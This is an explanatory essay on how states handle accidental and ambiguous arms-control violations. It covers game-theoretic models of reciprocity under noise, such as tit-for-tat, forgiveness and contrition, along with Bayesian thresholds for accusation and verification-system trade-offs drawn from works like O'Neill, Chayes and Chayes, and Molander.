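# Tolerance of accidental violations in arms control and international reciprocity

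## Accidental and ambiguous breaches, and why reciprocity makes them dangerous

Arms control agreements commit states to limit, reduce or give up particular weapons or military activities. Many of the best-known ones date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict nuclear tests, missile launchers and missile defences. Each party watches the other, and sooner or later each sees something that looks wrong, such as a launcher in a forbidden area or a count that is one too high. The cause may be cheating, but it may also be a mistake, a blurred photograph or a disagreement over wording. A state that tolerates accidental violations declines to retaliate, or retaliates less, when it thinks the cause may be innocent.

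### Keeping agreements without a court

Someone who suspects a breach of contract within a country can go to court, which decides whether a breach occurred and what follows from it. States mostly lack this remedy. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that an international tribunal can settle a dispute if the states involved consent, but compulsory settlement is not generally available. The state that believes itself wronged has to act as judge and enforcer in its own case, and its most obvious penalty is to stop complying too. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each side leaves the other's satellites alone because an attack on one would bring an attack in return.

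Game theorists represent this situation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each period, two states choose whether to comply with an agreement or break it, and neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The payoffs below come from Majeski's *Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation* (2004), a simulation study of relations between states. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

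| | B complies | B breaks the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 1, 1 | −3, 3 |
| **A breaks the agreement** | 3, −3 | −1, −1 |

If the two states met only once, A would do better by breaking the agreement whatever B did, since it would receive 3 rather than 1 if B complied and −1 rather than −3 if B did not. The same holds for B, so both would break the agreement and receive −1, although both would have received 1 by complying. If they meet repeatedly, a state that cheats today gains 2 more than it would by complying, but it may lose the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Whether that prospect deters it depends on the weight it gives to later periods, which Fearon and other writers on cooperation call the shadow of the future. Suppose A values a payoff in the next period at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and B would answer any breach by never complying again. Permanent compliance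 is then worth 1/(1 − δ) to A, and cheating is worth 3 − δ/(1 − δ), so compliance is at least as good as cheating when δ is one half or more.

The harshest rule a state might follow is permanent retaliation, which means never complying again after the other side commits a breach. Tit-for-tat is milder. The state complies in the first period, and in each later period it does what it saw the other side do in the previous one. Forgiveness means continuing to comply after an apparent breach, either always or with some probability.

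Fearon stresses that the model describes how states enforce an agreement, not how they bargain over its terms. The model also allows only full compliance or outright breach, although real infractions vary in size. Its most important simplification here is that each state sees correctly what the other has chosen. In practice there is noise, meaning any cause that makes a state's observed conduct differ from what it chose to do. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study noise in the form of random errors in carrying out a choice, such as an order that goes astray. Majeski adds cases where a state misreads what the other did, and regards the international environment as usually noisy in both ways.

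When states can misread each other's conduct, the threat of retaliation that sustains an agreement can trap them in a cycle of breaches even though neither wanted to cheat. Suppose both states follow tit-for-tat, and A's analysts once mistake B's compliance for a breach. A retaliates in the next period. B has seen only compliance from A until then, so it complies in that period and retaliates in the one after, when A has gone back to complying. The two continue to alternate, each receiving 3 in one period and −3 in the next, for an average of 0 instead of the 1 they received before. The cycle ends only if there is another error or one of them decides to let a breach pass. Under permanent retaliation, the same misreading leaves both with −1 in every period once B has responded to A's retaliation.

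### Four explanations for one photograph

Suppose two neighbouring states have agreed to keep all missile launchers at least 50 kilometres from their border. One of them photographs the other's territory by satellite and finds what appear to be two launchers 48 kilometres from the border. At least four explanations fit the photograph.

An accidental breach is conduct that breaks an agreement although the government did not intend to break it, as when a battalion commander on exercise misreads a map. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 study of verification by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a real case. President Nixon had ordered the destruction of all stocks of biological toxins so that the United States could comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, but CIA researchers hid samples, which came to light in 1975. Chayes and Chayes would add lack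 of means to negligence as a cause of such breaches. They feared that some of the Soviet Union's successor states, which had inherited a duty to destroy nuclear weapons, might not have the technical knowledge or the money to do it.

Or the shapes may not be launchers. They lie under netting, and two long lorries would look much the same from orbit, so it is uncertain whether the neighbour has breached the agreement at all.

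The governments might also agree that these are launchers and on where they stand, yet still dispute whether there has been a breach because the treaty's text is unclear. The border follows a river that is three kilometres wide at that point, and the treaty does not say which bank to measure from. Chayes and Chayes argue that such gaps are hard to avoid because drafters cannot foresee every application of their words, circumstances change, and negotiators who fail to settle a point sometimes use wording that each side can read in its own way. Longer treaties do not solve the problem, because a detailed list of prohibitions lets governments argue that whatever it omits is allowed.

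Finally, the government may have ordered the launchers forward to see what would happen, with the story about the map ready in case anyone complained. The other three cases are hard to handle because a government that cheats deliberately can claim that one of them applies. Chayes and Chayes report speculation that the Soviet Union tested the United States in roughly this way under the ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement on missile defences. On this account, it first sited radars farther from its borders than the text arguably allowed and then, when Washington did not react, built one even farther inland at Krasnoyarsk.

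A breach is ambiguous when conduct may or may not break the agreement, either because the facts are uncertain or because the text is unclear. More information will settle only the uncertainty about facts. A sharper photograph can show whether an object is a lorry, but not which river bank the negotiators had in mind. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives a rough count, in a footnote, of how often each problem arose in one dispute. Of twelve American accusations against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, six mainly concerned facts, two mainly concerned wording, two concerned both, and two fitted neither category. One of the last two was about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was regarded as a violation by both the Reagan administration and the Arms Control Association, a private group that disputed many of the other charges.

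Chayes and Chayes hold that states seldom violate a treaty on purpose, but they present this as a judgement from experience and concede that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Better record-keeping would not fully solve the problem, because a government that hides its cheating well enough will be recorded as careless or honest. In 1985 SIPRI could still write that no one had discovered a deliberate Soviet or American violation aimed at military advantage. That is no longer true. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* counts as violations both the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow later put right, and a missile that Russia deployed in breach of the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. A state that sees an apparent breach therefore has reason to think an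 innocent explanation quite likely, but cannot take one for granted.

### Punishing the innocent and excusing the guilty

A state in this position can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, finding a breach when the other party complied, or it can miss a breach, failing to detect or act on a real one. An accident falls between these cases because the breach is real but the government did not plan to cheat. A state that treats an accident as a plot correctly identifies the breach but misjudges the intention behind it, and the harm may be much the same as from a false alarm.

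With a given body of evidence, a state can usually reduce false alarms only by missing more breaches, and vice versa. Take an invented example in which a treaty allows 100 launchers and analysts count them each year from imperfect photographs. A government that accuses its neighbour whenever the count reaches 101 raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of the years when the neighbour is complying and misses 10 per cent of the years when it is cheating. Using the same photographs but a stricter standard of proof, a government that waits for a count of 103 cuts false alarms to 5 per cent but misses 40 per cent of breaches. As O'Neill observes, a government could boast of missing nothing by declaring a violation however weak the evidence, but it would then accuse every innocent partner as well, and the treaty would collapse.

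Only better evidence can reduce missed violations and false alarms at the same time. In O'Neill's example, the poorer of two warning systems signals guilt in 30 per cent of cases where the other side has cheated and in 20 per cent of cases where it has not. The better system does so in 76 per cent and 10 per cent of cases, respectively. Even with the better system, the government must choose how much proof to demand, and it will make some errors whatever it chooses.

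Small error rates also add up over the life of a treaty. If the neighbour complies for ten years and each year's count is independent, a 20 per cent annual rate of false alarms gives an 89 per cent chance of at least one, and a 5 per cent rate gives a chance of about 40 per cent. Under permanent retaliation a single false alarm ends the agreement, so even the more cautious standard would leave a treaty between two honest states in serious danger.

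These figures support leniency, and so does what is known about how governments respond to accusations. SIPRI's study argues that publicly accusing a state would be a serious error when subordinates may have acted by mistake or without authority. No state likes to admit incompetence or insubordination, and foreign charges tend to make officials protect the culprits when they might otherwise have corrected the fault quietly.

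The argument against tolerating violations is as old as modern arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) maintained that the risk of detection deters a potential violator only if it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. On this view, a government that detects breaches but does not respond gets little deterrence from its satellites. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research institute, similarly complains that Washington is reluctant to confront non-compliance because it puts the survival of the arms control process ahead of whether opponents are keeping the terms.

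The payoff table gives a rough idea of where leniency starts to invite cheating. If a state breaks the agreement in every period, and the other side lets a share q of these breaches pass and answers each of the rest with one period of retaliation, the cheater receives 3 after a breach that passes and −1 after one that does not, an average of 4q − 1. Honest compliance, leaving false alarms aside, would have brought it 1. Cheating is therefore more profitable than complying once more than half of all breaches go unanswered. The cheater benefits equally whether a breach is missed or forgiven, so if monitoring misses 40 breaches in every 100, the other side can forgive only about ten more before it reaches that threshold. The payoffs are illustrative and different ones would change these figures, but poorer monitoring would still leave less room for forgiveness.

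A state must decide how much to overlook and how to do so without inviting abuse. Preventing abuse is harder because the other side can adapt to the state's policy. If a government announces that it will ignore two extra launchers, the other side may deploy them deliberately, but if it keeps its limits secret, an honest partner may not know which mistakes will bring retaliation. The problem now extends beyond weapons. An article in War on the Rocks proposes an agreement on artificial intelligence whose parties would decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow.

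In practice, a suspected breach goes through several stages before anyone retaliates. It starts with a signal, such as a photograph, a seismic reading or an informer's report. Officials then judge it by comparing what they think happened with what the treaty requires. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, the data or the obligations are often unclear at this stage, which is why American compliance findings carry labels such as "likely violation". If the two governments are willing, they then consult, and the suspected party can explain what happened or put it right. Finally, the other state chooses its response, which may be to do nothing. Judgement and consultation each give a state a chance to find out that the signal was misleading, but simple tit-for-tat skips both stages.

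## What happens when rivals retaliate on mistaken information

Political scientists began in the mid-1980s to study how noise affects reciprocity, soon after Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments had made tit-for-tat famous. Most of the tournament games had no noise. Later researchers added it, at first to explain arms races and then to look for rules of conduct that would work despite errors.

### Arms races between badly informed rivals

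Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, asked how a state might slow an arms race with a rival it cannot fully understand. They compared acting alone, for instance by cancelling a weapon unconditionally, with negotiating and with tacit bargaining, in which the state uses its own building programme to show the rival what restraint would bring. Four kinds of uncertainty make slowing the race harder: the rival may lie about its plans, intelligence may be too poor to show what it has built, its actions may be ambiguous, and either government may fail to control its own forces. Their historical cases are arms races that ended without war, such as the one between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866.

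They represented a race as a game with two choices, repeated for as long as the rivalry lasts. A round takes as long as a state needs to notice and answer the other side's move, so states that can respond within a week play one round a week. They left out Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both sides, because they thought it too unstable to describe a race that goes on for years. In their analysis, uncertainty can start races as well as prolong them, because some combinations of preferences can produce a race only when information is poor.

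Later work emphasized the distinction between failures of control, such as an order that goes astray, and failures of perception, in which a state misreads what its rival did. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023) illustrates a failure of control with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which Washington blamed on an outdated map. Nobody disputed that the bombs had hit the embassy. After a failure of perception, the two governments do not agree that there was a breach, and a remedy that works for failures of control may not work.

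Two of the three researchers, Downs and Rocke, then simulated tacit bargaining. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987) defines it as an attempt to change another state's policy through conduct, without relying on diplomatic exchanges. It quotes a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that comes close to this definition. The United States would build 400 small missiles but temporarily set aside half of its existing forces, sending submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth on missile silos. It would make the change permanent if the Soviet Union followed within six weeks.

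In the simulation, two states add to their arsenals turn by turn. The burden of an increase grows with the square of its size, because very large increases strain industry and politics. Each state therefore has a rate of building that suits it best whatever the other does, and both start at that rate. State A then makes a cooperative gesture by building less, and state B follows one of three rules. Under plain reciprocity, B copies A's last change. Under Deadlock, the usual name for a preference for racing over mutual restraint, B keeps building at the same rate. Under cautious reciprocity, B answers a gesture with a smaller one. For example, if both have been adding ten missiles a turn and A adds only six, B adds eight.

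Downs and Rocke ran seven strategies for A against these three rules and worked out which did best, depending on how likely A thought each rule to be. They also gave the states a bias in perceiving each other's moves. They thought a smaller bias would have been "historically naive", while a larger one made tacit bargaining almost impossible. They acknowledge that the simulation could not show things getting much worse, because the arms race was already at full speed when it began, and they add that a slower start would have reinforced their conclusions. Two states under a treaty start from restraint, so they have more to lose from a misreading than the simulated states had. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, consider tacit bargaining especially relevant to maintaining treaties. A government bargains tacitly when it responds to a suspected breach by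 moving a few launchers and says nothing.

### Random shocks and the direction of error

Errors can also be random rather than consistently biased. In 1987, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor modeled how random shocks affect reciprocity. In his model, as Herrera and Kydd describe it, players choose how much to cooperate on a continuous scale and cannot observe each other's choices directly, so a player that gets a poor result cannot be sure whether the other side or bad luck was to blame. A rule of returning somewhat more cooperation than was received did well under these conditions.

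Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) tested the idea in a computer tournament with noise. Tit-for-tat, the winner of Axelrod's noiseless tournament, did rather poorly, while strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective. Because a tournament's result depends on which strategies enter it, *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bendor 1993) examined large classes of strategies instead of particular ones. It found that imperfect monitoring creates a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit, but that random shocks can raise the payoffs of some strategies that never break an agreement first.

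The effect of errors depends on their direction. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, distinguished negative noise, which turns cooperation into defection, from positive noise, which turns defection into cooperation, and neutral noise, which does both. He simulated populations in which all players used the same strategy and populations in which strategies varied. Negative noise led players that were quick to retaliate into alternating reprisals or permanent defection. Positive noise helped forgiving players escape such feuds, because an intended reprisal sometimes became cooperation, but it also left them open to exploitation. Signorino thought negative noise was the more common kind between states.

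Contrite tit-for-tat was one of the best performers in these simulations. Under this rule, a state that knows it broke the agreement by accident accepts one round of punishment without retaliating. If the accident happens in period 2, the other side retaliates in period 3 and both comply again from period 4. Wu and Axelrod also found contrition highly effective if the other players had adapted to noise. If they had not, a generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some defections unpunished, was the better choice.

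Contrition depends on both players knowing afterwards whose move went wrong, as they do in these simulations but often do not in arms control. A state that has set off a false alarm does not think it has done anything wrong, so it treats the punishment as an unprovoked breach and retaliates. Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament in which each act of cooperation had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong in execution and a 10 per cent chance of looking like defection to the other side. Two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points a round, when mutual cooperation was worth 5 and mutual defection 2.

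The rule that most often dominated Herrera and Kydd's populations did not try to settle who was to blame. A player following it returned to cooperation after two rounds of mutual punishment, or when it had defected alone and the other side did the same in the next round. Two such players averaged 3.89. A forgiving form of tit-for-tat averaged only 2.52 against itself, but it overlooked just 5 per cent of apparent defections, which is very little at that level of noise.

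### One misreading in a hundred

Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. To see why, suppose two states play tit-for-tat, and let *d* be the probability that a state retaliates in a given period, meaning that it breaks the agreement because it believes the other side broke it in the previous period.

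Suppose that errors run both ways: a state mistakes compliance for breach with probability *e*, and breach for compliance with the same probability. It will retaliate next period if the other side retaliated and it saw this correctly, which has probability *d*(1 − *e*), or if the other side complied and it misread this, which has probability (1 − *d*)*e*. In the long run *d* stops changing, so

*d* = *d*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *d*)*e*.

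Subtracting *d*(1 − *e*) from both sides leaves *de* = (1 − *d*)*e*. The error rate *e* cancels out, so *d* = 1/2. Each state ends up complying half the time however rare the errors are, and better monitoring only delays the decline. With an error rate of 1 per cent, two states that start by complying will each be retaliating about a quarter of the time after 34 periods.

If the only possible error is to mistake compliance for breach, the outcome is worse. A state retaliates whenever the other side did, and also whenever the other side's compliance is misread as a breach. In the long run, the probability of retaliation *d* must satisfy *d* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*e*, which holds only when *d* = 1. Both states end in permanent retaliation because nothing interrupts a feud once it has begun. The probability that a state is still complying after *t* periods is (1 − *e*)^*t*, since every response in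 the chain leading to that point must have been based on a correct reading. At an error rate of 1 per cent, this probability falls to a half after 69 periods, which is less than six years for states that respond within a month, and to a tenth after about 230 periods.

If each state overlooks an apparent breach with probability *g* and false alarms remain the only error, the new long-run rate of retaliation follows in a few steps.

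1. A state sees an apparent breach if the other side retaliated, or if it complied and set off a false alarm. The probability is *d* + (1 − *d*)*e*.
2. It answers only a share 1 − *g* of the apparent breaches it sees, so in the long run *d* = (1 − *g*)[*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*].
3. Multiplying out gives *d* = (1 − *g*)*e* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)*d*.
4. Moving the terms in *d* to the left gives *d*[1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)] = (1 − *g*)*e*.
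5. Dividing by the bracket gives the formula:

*d* = (1 − *g*)*e* / [1 − (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)].

The table shows the share of periods in which each state retaliates.

| False-alarm rate | Overlooks none | Overlooks 1 in 10 | Overlooks 1 in 3 | Overlooks 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 100% | 31% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 47% | 17% | 9% |

A little forgiveness makes a large difference because it ends the retaliation that follows each mistake. If each state overlooks an apparent breach with probability *g* and errors are rare, a false alarm leads on average to (1 − *g*)/*g* acts of retaliation by the two states together before one of them declines to retaliate. That is nine acts if each state overlooks one apparent breach in ten, but only two if each overlooks one in three. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in forgiveness, and moving from one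 in three to one in two adds little at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier (1 each for mutual compliance, −1 each for mutual breach, and 3 and −3 when only one side breaks the agreement), a state's average payoff is 1 − 2*d*. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, two strict states therefore fall to −1 in the long run, while two that overlook one apparent breach in three keep 0.96. One forgiving state can prevent the collapse even if its partner remains strict. If it overlooks one apparent breach in three and its partner overlooks none, the forgiving state retaliates in about 4 per cent of periods and the strict one in about 5 per cent, and the forgiving state averages 0.88.

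### How much a cheat can get away with

Molander held that a state could be generous in this way without risking exploitation. The rough limit given earlier, that cheating pays once more than half of all breaches go unanswered, left false alarms aside. They tighten it, because a state that suffers some retaliation even when it complies has less to lose by cheating. If its partner's monitoring misses a share *m* of real breaches, the state faces retaliation with probability (1 − *g*)*e* when it complies and (1 − *g*)(1 − *m*) when it cheats. Cheating thus raises the chance of retaliation by (1 − *g*)(1 − *e* − *m*). It gains the state 2 at once, and an act of retaliation costs 4 in the next period. For a state that values the next period as much as this one, cheating does not pay so long as

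(1 − *g*)(1 − *e* − *m*) ≥ 1/2.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a policy of overlooking one apparent breach in three therefore keeps cheating unprofitable as long as monitoring misses no more than 24 per cent of real breaches. If monitoring misses half, even a state that answers every apparent breach with one period of retaliation cannot make cheating unprofitable. A rival that cares less about the future needs stricter treatment at every level of monitoring. These limits hold only if the rival makes the same calculation. Pool and Grofman, in *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, cite an earlier analysis showing that small variations in the probability of reciprocation should affect a player who optimises, but few governments know a rival's rate of forgiveness to within a few percentage points.

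Missed breaches also weaken the case for forgiveness because, between two honest states, a missed reprisal ends a feud just as a forgiven one does. If neither state forgives deliberately, the long-run rate of retaliation is *e*/(*e* + *m*), or 9 per cent when false alarms run at 1 per cent and monitoring misses one breach in ten. These states already get most of the benefit of a policy of overlooking one breach in ten. Deliberate forgiveness therefore helps them less than the table suggests, and it lets a dishonest rival get away with more. Bendor and Signorino found the same trade-off by more general methods.

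Regular forgiveness is easier to exploit than random forgiveness. A state playing tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two apparent breaches in a row, so a rival can cheat every other period without provoking retaliation. In Herrera and Kydd's tournament, a player that alternated between cooperation and defection averaged 4.28 against tit-for-two-tats, the highest score in the table, while tit-for-two-tats averaged 2.93. Tit-for-two-tats was still among the better rules at limiting the scores of players that always defected, which averaged 2.03 against it. Those players averaged 3.18 against the rule that lets go of blame, because it kept returning to cooperation.

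All of this assumes that the rival prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Deadlock, at least one side has the opposite preference, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advises analysts who observe conflict to suspect Deadlock before they ask why states with a common interest failed to cooperate. Majeski gives such a state 1 for mutual defection and −1 for mutual cooperation. With those payoffs, breaking the agreement raises its payoff by 4 and retaliation lowers it by 2, so no amount of strictness will make it comply. Strictness still limits the damage to its partner. If a Deadlock rival cheats in every period and the partner sees this correctly, the partner averages −1 by retaliating every time and −1.67 by overlooking one breach in three.

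A state rarely knows which kind of rival it faces, so it has to weigh the possible gain from forgiveness against the possible loss. Against an honest but strict rival with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, overlooking one breach in three raises the long-run average from −1 to 0.88, a gain of 1.88. Against a Deadlock rival, it lowers the average by 0.67. By this rough comparison, forgiveness is the better policy unless the state thinks Deadlock is at least 74 per cent likely. The comparison overstates the case for forgiveness, because two strict states responding monthly would take decades to approach −1, and because a single breach in a real arms race may do far more harm than the payoffs reflect. But a state can also learn about its rival over time, which would reduce the loss from an early period of forgiveness.

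Many rivals probably fall between the honest partner and Deadlock. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish three types of state in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. A very tough state has the strongest inclination to arm, and a normal one arms only if it is almost sure that its opponent will. A fairly tough state prefers to do whatever it thinks its opponent is most likely to do. Mistaken retaliation does the most harm with a fairly tough state, because it can persuade one that was willing to hold back to arm instead.

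### Matching part of a build-up

A model with only two choices poorly describes behavior near a treaty limit. Herrera and Kydd imagine an agreement that limits each side to 1,000 warheads. Going from 990 to 1,000 complies with it and going from 1,000 to 1,010 breaches it, though the two increases are strategically almost the same. Unless a state sets a minimum size for the breaches it answers, it has to respond to ten extra warheads exactly as it would to a thousand.

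In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) objects that repeated prisoner's dilemmas also leave out the fact that weapons accumulate and can be used to attack. In the paper's simplest alternative model, two states decide in each period whether to build one more unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the ratio of the attacker's arms to the defender's is high enough. Both states build until neither could reach that ratio by adding one unit while the other stood still. If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms, they stop at three units each, because one more unit would give a ratio of only 4 to 3. At two units each, one more would give 3 to 2, which would make an attack worthwhile. An unauthorised unit that is harmless between large arsenals can therefore be decisive between small ones, so deep reductions leave less room for tolerance.

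In a model with levels, a state can choose how strongly to respond as well as whether to respond. Suppose two states have agreed on 100 launchers each, and each exceeds that limit by a fraction *k* of the excess it saw on the other side in the previous period. Assume for now that they can remove launchers as easily as they add them. A's analysts once count 110 launchers when B has 100. If both states match in full (*k* = 1), A goes to 110, then B goes to 110 as A returns to 100, and they continue to alternate in this way indefinitely. If both match only half (*k* = 0.5), A goes to 105, then B to between 102 and 103, then A to about 101. The excess falls below one launcher at the fourth response, compared with the 22nd when *k* is 0.9.

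Weapons are in practice harder to scrap than to build, so a mistake can permanently enlarge both arsenals. If neither state ever removes a launcher, full matching after the same misreading leaves both at 110. Half matching leaves A at 105 and B between 102 and 103, so it also limits the lasting increase.

A persistent bias is harder to contain. If each state always counts ten launchers too many on the other side and matches a fraction *k* of the excess it counts, the actual excess *x* settles where *x* = *k*(*x* + 10), which gives *x* = 10*k*/(1 − *k*). Matching half keeps each state 10 launchers above the limit, and matching nine-tenths keeps it 90 above. Under full matching, the excess grows by ten every period and never settles. Downs and Rocke's cautious reciprocity is a poor safeguard here because it halves only the response to restraint. The cautious state copies the other side's increases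 in full, up to its own preferred rate of building.

Partial matching lets a deliberate cheat keep part of its lead. If a rival goes 20 launchers over the limit and the other state responds with ten, the rival keeps a lead of ten. To gain the same lead against a state that matches nine-tenths of the excess, it would have to build and pay for 100 extra launchers. Matching a larger fraction therefore deters cheating better, but mistakes take longer to clear up. Which matters more depends on what a lead of ten would let the rival do. In Fearon's model, if an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms, that lead would be too small for a successful attack on a state with 100 launchers but large enough against a state with 20.

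## How a suspicious signal becomes an accusation

Intelligence officers usually have ambiguous evidence of a breach, such as a faint seismic trace or a blurred photograph, and their government has to decide whether it is enough to act on. Models of repeated games usually simplify this by assuming that a state either sees an apparent breach or does not, with errors at a fixed rate. O'Neill breaks the government's decision down into what it suspected beforehand, how strongly the new evidence points to a breach, and what the government stands to gain or lose by accusing.

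### Suspicion, evidence and belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines prior suspicion with the strength of the evidence. Let *s* be the probability that a government gave to a breach before the evidence arrived, based on what it knows of the other side's aims and habits. Let *h* be the probability that such evidence would turn up if the other side had broken the agreement, and *f* the probability that it would turn up if the other side had complied. The government's belief in a breach should then be

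*b* = *sh* / [*sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*].

The arithmetic is easier with odds, the probability of a breach divided by the probability of compliance. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, *h*/*f*, where *h* is the probability of seeing that evidence if there is a breach and *f* is the probability of seeing it if there is not. Suppose that shapes under netting appear on 60 per cent of photographs when a neighbour has moved launchers forward and on 20 per cent when it has not. The ratio is then 3. An analyst who thought a breach 10 per cent likely goes from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, or 25 per cent. A colleague who began at 50 per cent ends at 75 per cent. They disagree about the neighbour's guilt even though both have reasoned correctly from the same photograph. O'Neill thinks different starting estimates could explain part of the American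 quarrel over Soviet compliance in the 1980s.

Whether to accuse also depends on the consequences. O'Neill gives each possible outcome a value:

| | Other side broke the agreement | Other side complied |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuse** | V1 | V2 |
| **Do not accuse** | V3 | V4 |

Accusing is the better choice when *b*V1 + (1 − *b*)V2 is greater than *b*V3 + (1 − *b*)V4. Rearranged, this means accusing only when

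*b* > (V4 − V2) / [(V4 − V2) + (V1 − V3)].

Here V4 − V2 is the loss from accusing an innocent partner, and V1 − V3 is the loss from leaving a breach unchallenged. If the two are equal, the government should accuse once it thinks a breach more likely than not. If the loss from a wrongful accusation is nine times as large, it should wait until it is 90 per cent sure. The formula therefore gives a tolerance threshold, which is how certain the government must be before it accuses. A government that values the treaty highly will set this threshold higher than one that would be glad if the treaty ended.

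### Why one detection rate is not enough

American officials used to describe verification with a single number. In 1979 Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that "high confidence" meant a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and "low" meant a 10 to 50 per cent chance. O'Neill calls this "detection-talk". It leaves out false alarms, and it suggests that a violation is either detected or not, although evidence comes in degrees.

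O'Neill prefers the identification curve, which engineers developed under another name and seismologists use to tell explosions from earthquakes. Its horizontal axis shows the probability of accusing a state that complied, and its vertical axis shows the probability of accusing one that cheated. Each point on the curve represents a standard of proof. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the government never accuses, to the top right, where it always does. In the earlier example of a 100-launcher limit, one point represents accusing at a count of 101, which gives a 20 per cent chance of accusing a compliant state and a 90 per cent chance of accusing a cheater. Another represents waiting for a count of 103, which lowers those chances to 5 and 60 per cent.

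The slope of the curve shows how strongly the marginal evidence points to cheating. In the launcher example, counts of 101 or 102 occur in 30 per cent of the years when the neighbour cheats and 15 per cent of the years when it complies, a likelihood ratio of 2. Counts of 103 or more have a ratio of 12. The curve therefore rises steeply at first and then flattens as the government acts on weaker evidence. A system that could not distinguish cheating from compliance would produce a straight diagonal, and a better system's curve lies above and to the left of a poorer one's. Two governments with the same instruments have the same curve, but a trusting one will pick a point near the bottom and a suspicious one a point near the top.

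Seismologists can draw such curves from records of past earthquakes and nuclear tests. But O'Neill points out that the states that carried out those tests were not trying to hide them. A realistic curve for secret tests needs a physical model of concealment methods.

### A better system with more doubtful alarms

In 1981 Eugene Rostow, then head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the Reagan administration would seek verification provisions that made ambiguous situations less likely. O'Neill built a game to show that pursuing this aim can lead a government to choose the worse of two verification systems.

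One state decides whether to cheat, knowing how good the observer's monitoring is. The observer then receives a signal of guilt or innocence and decides whether to accuse. The observer's payoff is 1 if the other state complies and is not accused, 0 after any accusation, and −1 if the other state cheats and is not accused, so it should accuse only when it thinks a breach is more than 50 per cent likely. The other state receives 0 for complying and −1 for cheating and being accused. If it cheats and is not accused, it gains an amount that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1 and is unknown to the observer. O'Neill worked out the equilibrium for the two warning systems described earlier. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own policy.

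| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty signal after a breach | 30% | 76% |
| Guilty signal after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Belief in a breach after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Belief in a breach after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

In 1,000 such cases under the old system, the other state would cheat in 533. The system would raise an alarm in 160 of those and in 93 of the 467 honest cases, so 63 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Under the new system, the other state would cheat in only 116 cases. The system would raise an alarm in 88 of those and in 88 of the 884 honest cases, so only half of its alarms would be correct. An alarm from the new system is much stronger evidence of cheating, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 against 1.5, but better monitoring deters cheating and so cuts the odds of it before any alarm by a factor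 of almost nine. An observer who ignored this deterrent effect would put the probability of a breach after an alarm at 90 per cent instead of 50.

The figure of exactly 50 per cent follows from the payoffs. If the observer accused after every guilty signal from the new system, cheating would never be worthwhile. Every guilty signal would then be false, so the observer would stop acting on them, and cheating would become worthwhile again. The two sides settle in between, with the observer accusing after 62 per cent of guilty signals. It will do this only if, after a guilty signal, it is indifferent between accusing and keeping quiet.

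The old system's alarms are clearer, but it misses far more breaches. It gives an innocent signal in 747 of the 1,000 cases, and half of those involve a breach. The new system gives an innocent signal in 824 cases, and 28 of those involve a breach. A government that chose between the systems by how sure it felt after an alarm would pick the old one and put up with more than four times as much cheating. O'Neill reports that the new system raises the observer's average payoff from 0.73 to 0.89, but the stated payoffs give a rise from 0 to 0.77, which strengthens the case for the new system.

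O'Neill chose the numbers to show that a better monitoring system can make alarms more ambiguous, but it does not always do so. The result depends on deterrence, and better satellites do not deter accidents, such as a battalion commander misreading a map. Where most breaches are accidents, prior suspicion hardly changes and better evidence makes alarms more reliable. By deterring deliberate breaches, better monitoring also makes a confirmed breach more likely to be an accident, so there is more reason to consider an innocent explanation even when the facts are certain. If 5 per cent of the governments that choose to comply suffer an accidental breach, and this does not alter either side's strategy, accidents make up 4 per cent of all breaches under the old system and 28 per cent under the new one.

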